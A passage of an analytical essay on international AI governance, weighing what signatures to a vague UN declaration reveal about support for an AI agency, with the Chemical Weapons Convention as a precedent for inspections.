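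The pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because most people who comment on AI have no power to make treaties. If neither the United States nor China were among the first 22 countries to sign, that would show little, since only about one UN member in nine signed and two countries picked at random would both be missing nearly four times in five. Trump's explicit refusal is much better evidence than an absence from the list.

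Individual cases are also mixed. Guterres was less specific about an agency in his last weeks in office than in 2023, so nearing the end of his term did not make him bolder. Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris summit that dropped safety from its programme, but according to Aguirre he was pressing for stronger controls at the UN in September 2026. He was president both times, so his office can't explain the change, though the summer's incidents might. Power makes an endorsement riskier but does not rule one out, since the American government proposed the Baruch Plan when no other country had the bomb.

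Vague wording does seem to attract more signatories. More than 30 countries joined the Finnish-Norwegian declaration, while the more specific proposals at the same General Assembly each came from one or two governments. Türkiye called for a UN convention, Singapore called for a framework convention, and Germany and Singapore called for mandatory testing and incident reporting. The comparison is rough because Finland and Norway had collected signatures, while the other proposals were made in speeches, which don't need any. Finland and Norway could test how much the wording matters by circulating a second text that includes a right of inspection and counting how many countries still sign.

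A precise text can win broad support. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out detailed inspections and has 193 members. But negotiators spent more than a decade on it, and Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran and its own Kurdish population had shown the danger. No member has ever demanded a surprise inspection of a suspected site, though the convention allows it. Supporters of an AI agency can reasonably accept a vague declaration as a start, provided they don't assume its signatories would support inspections.
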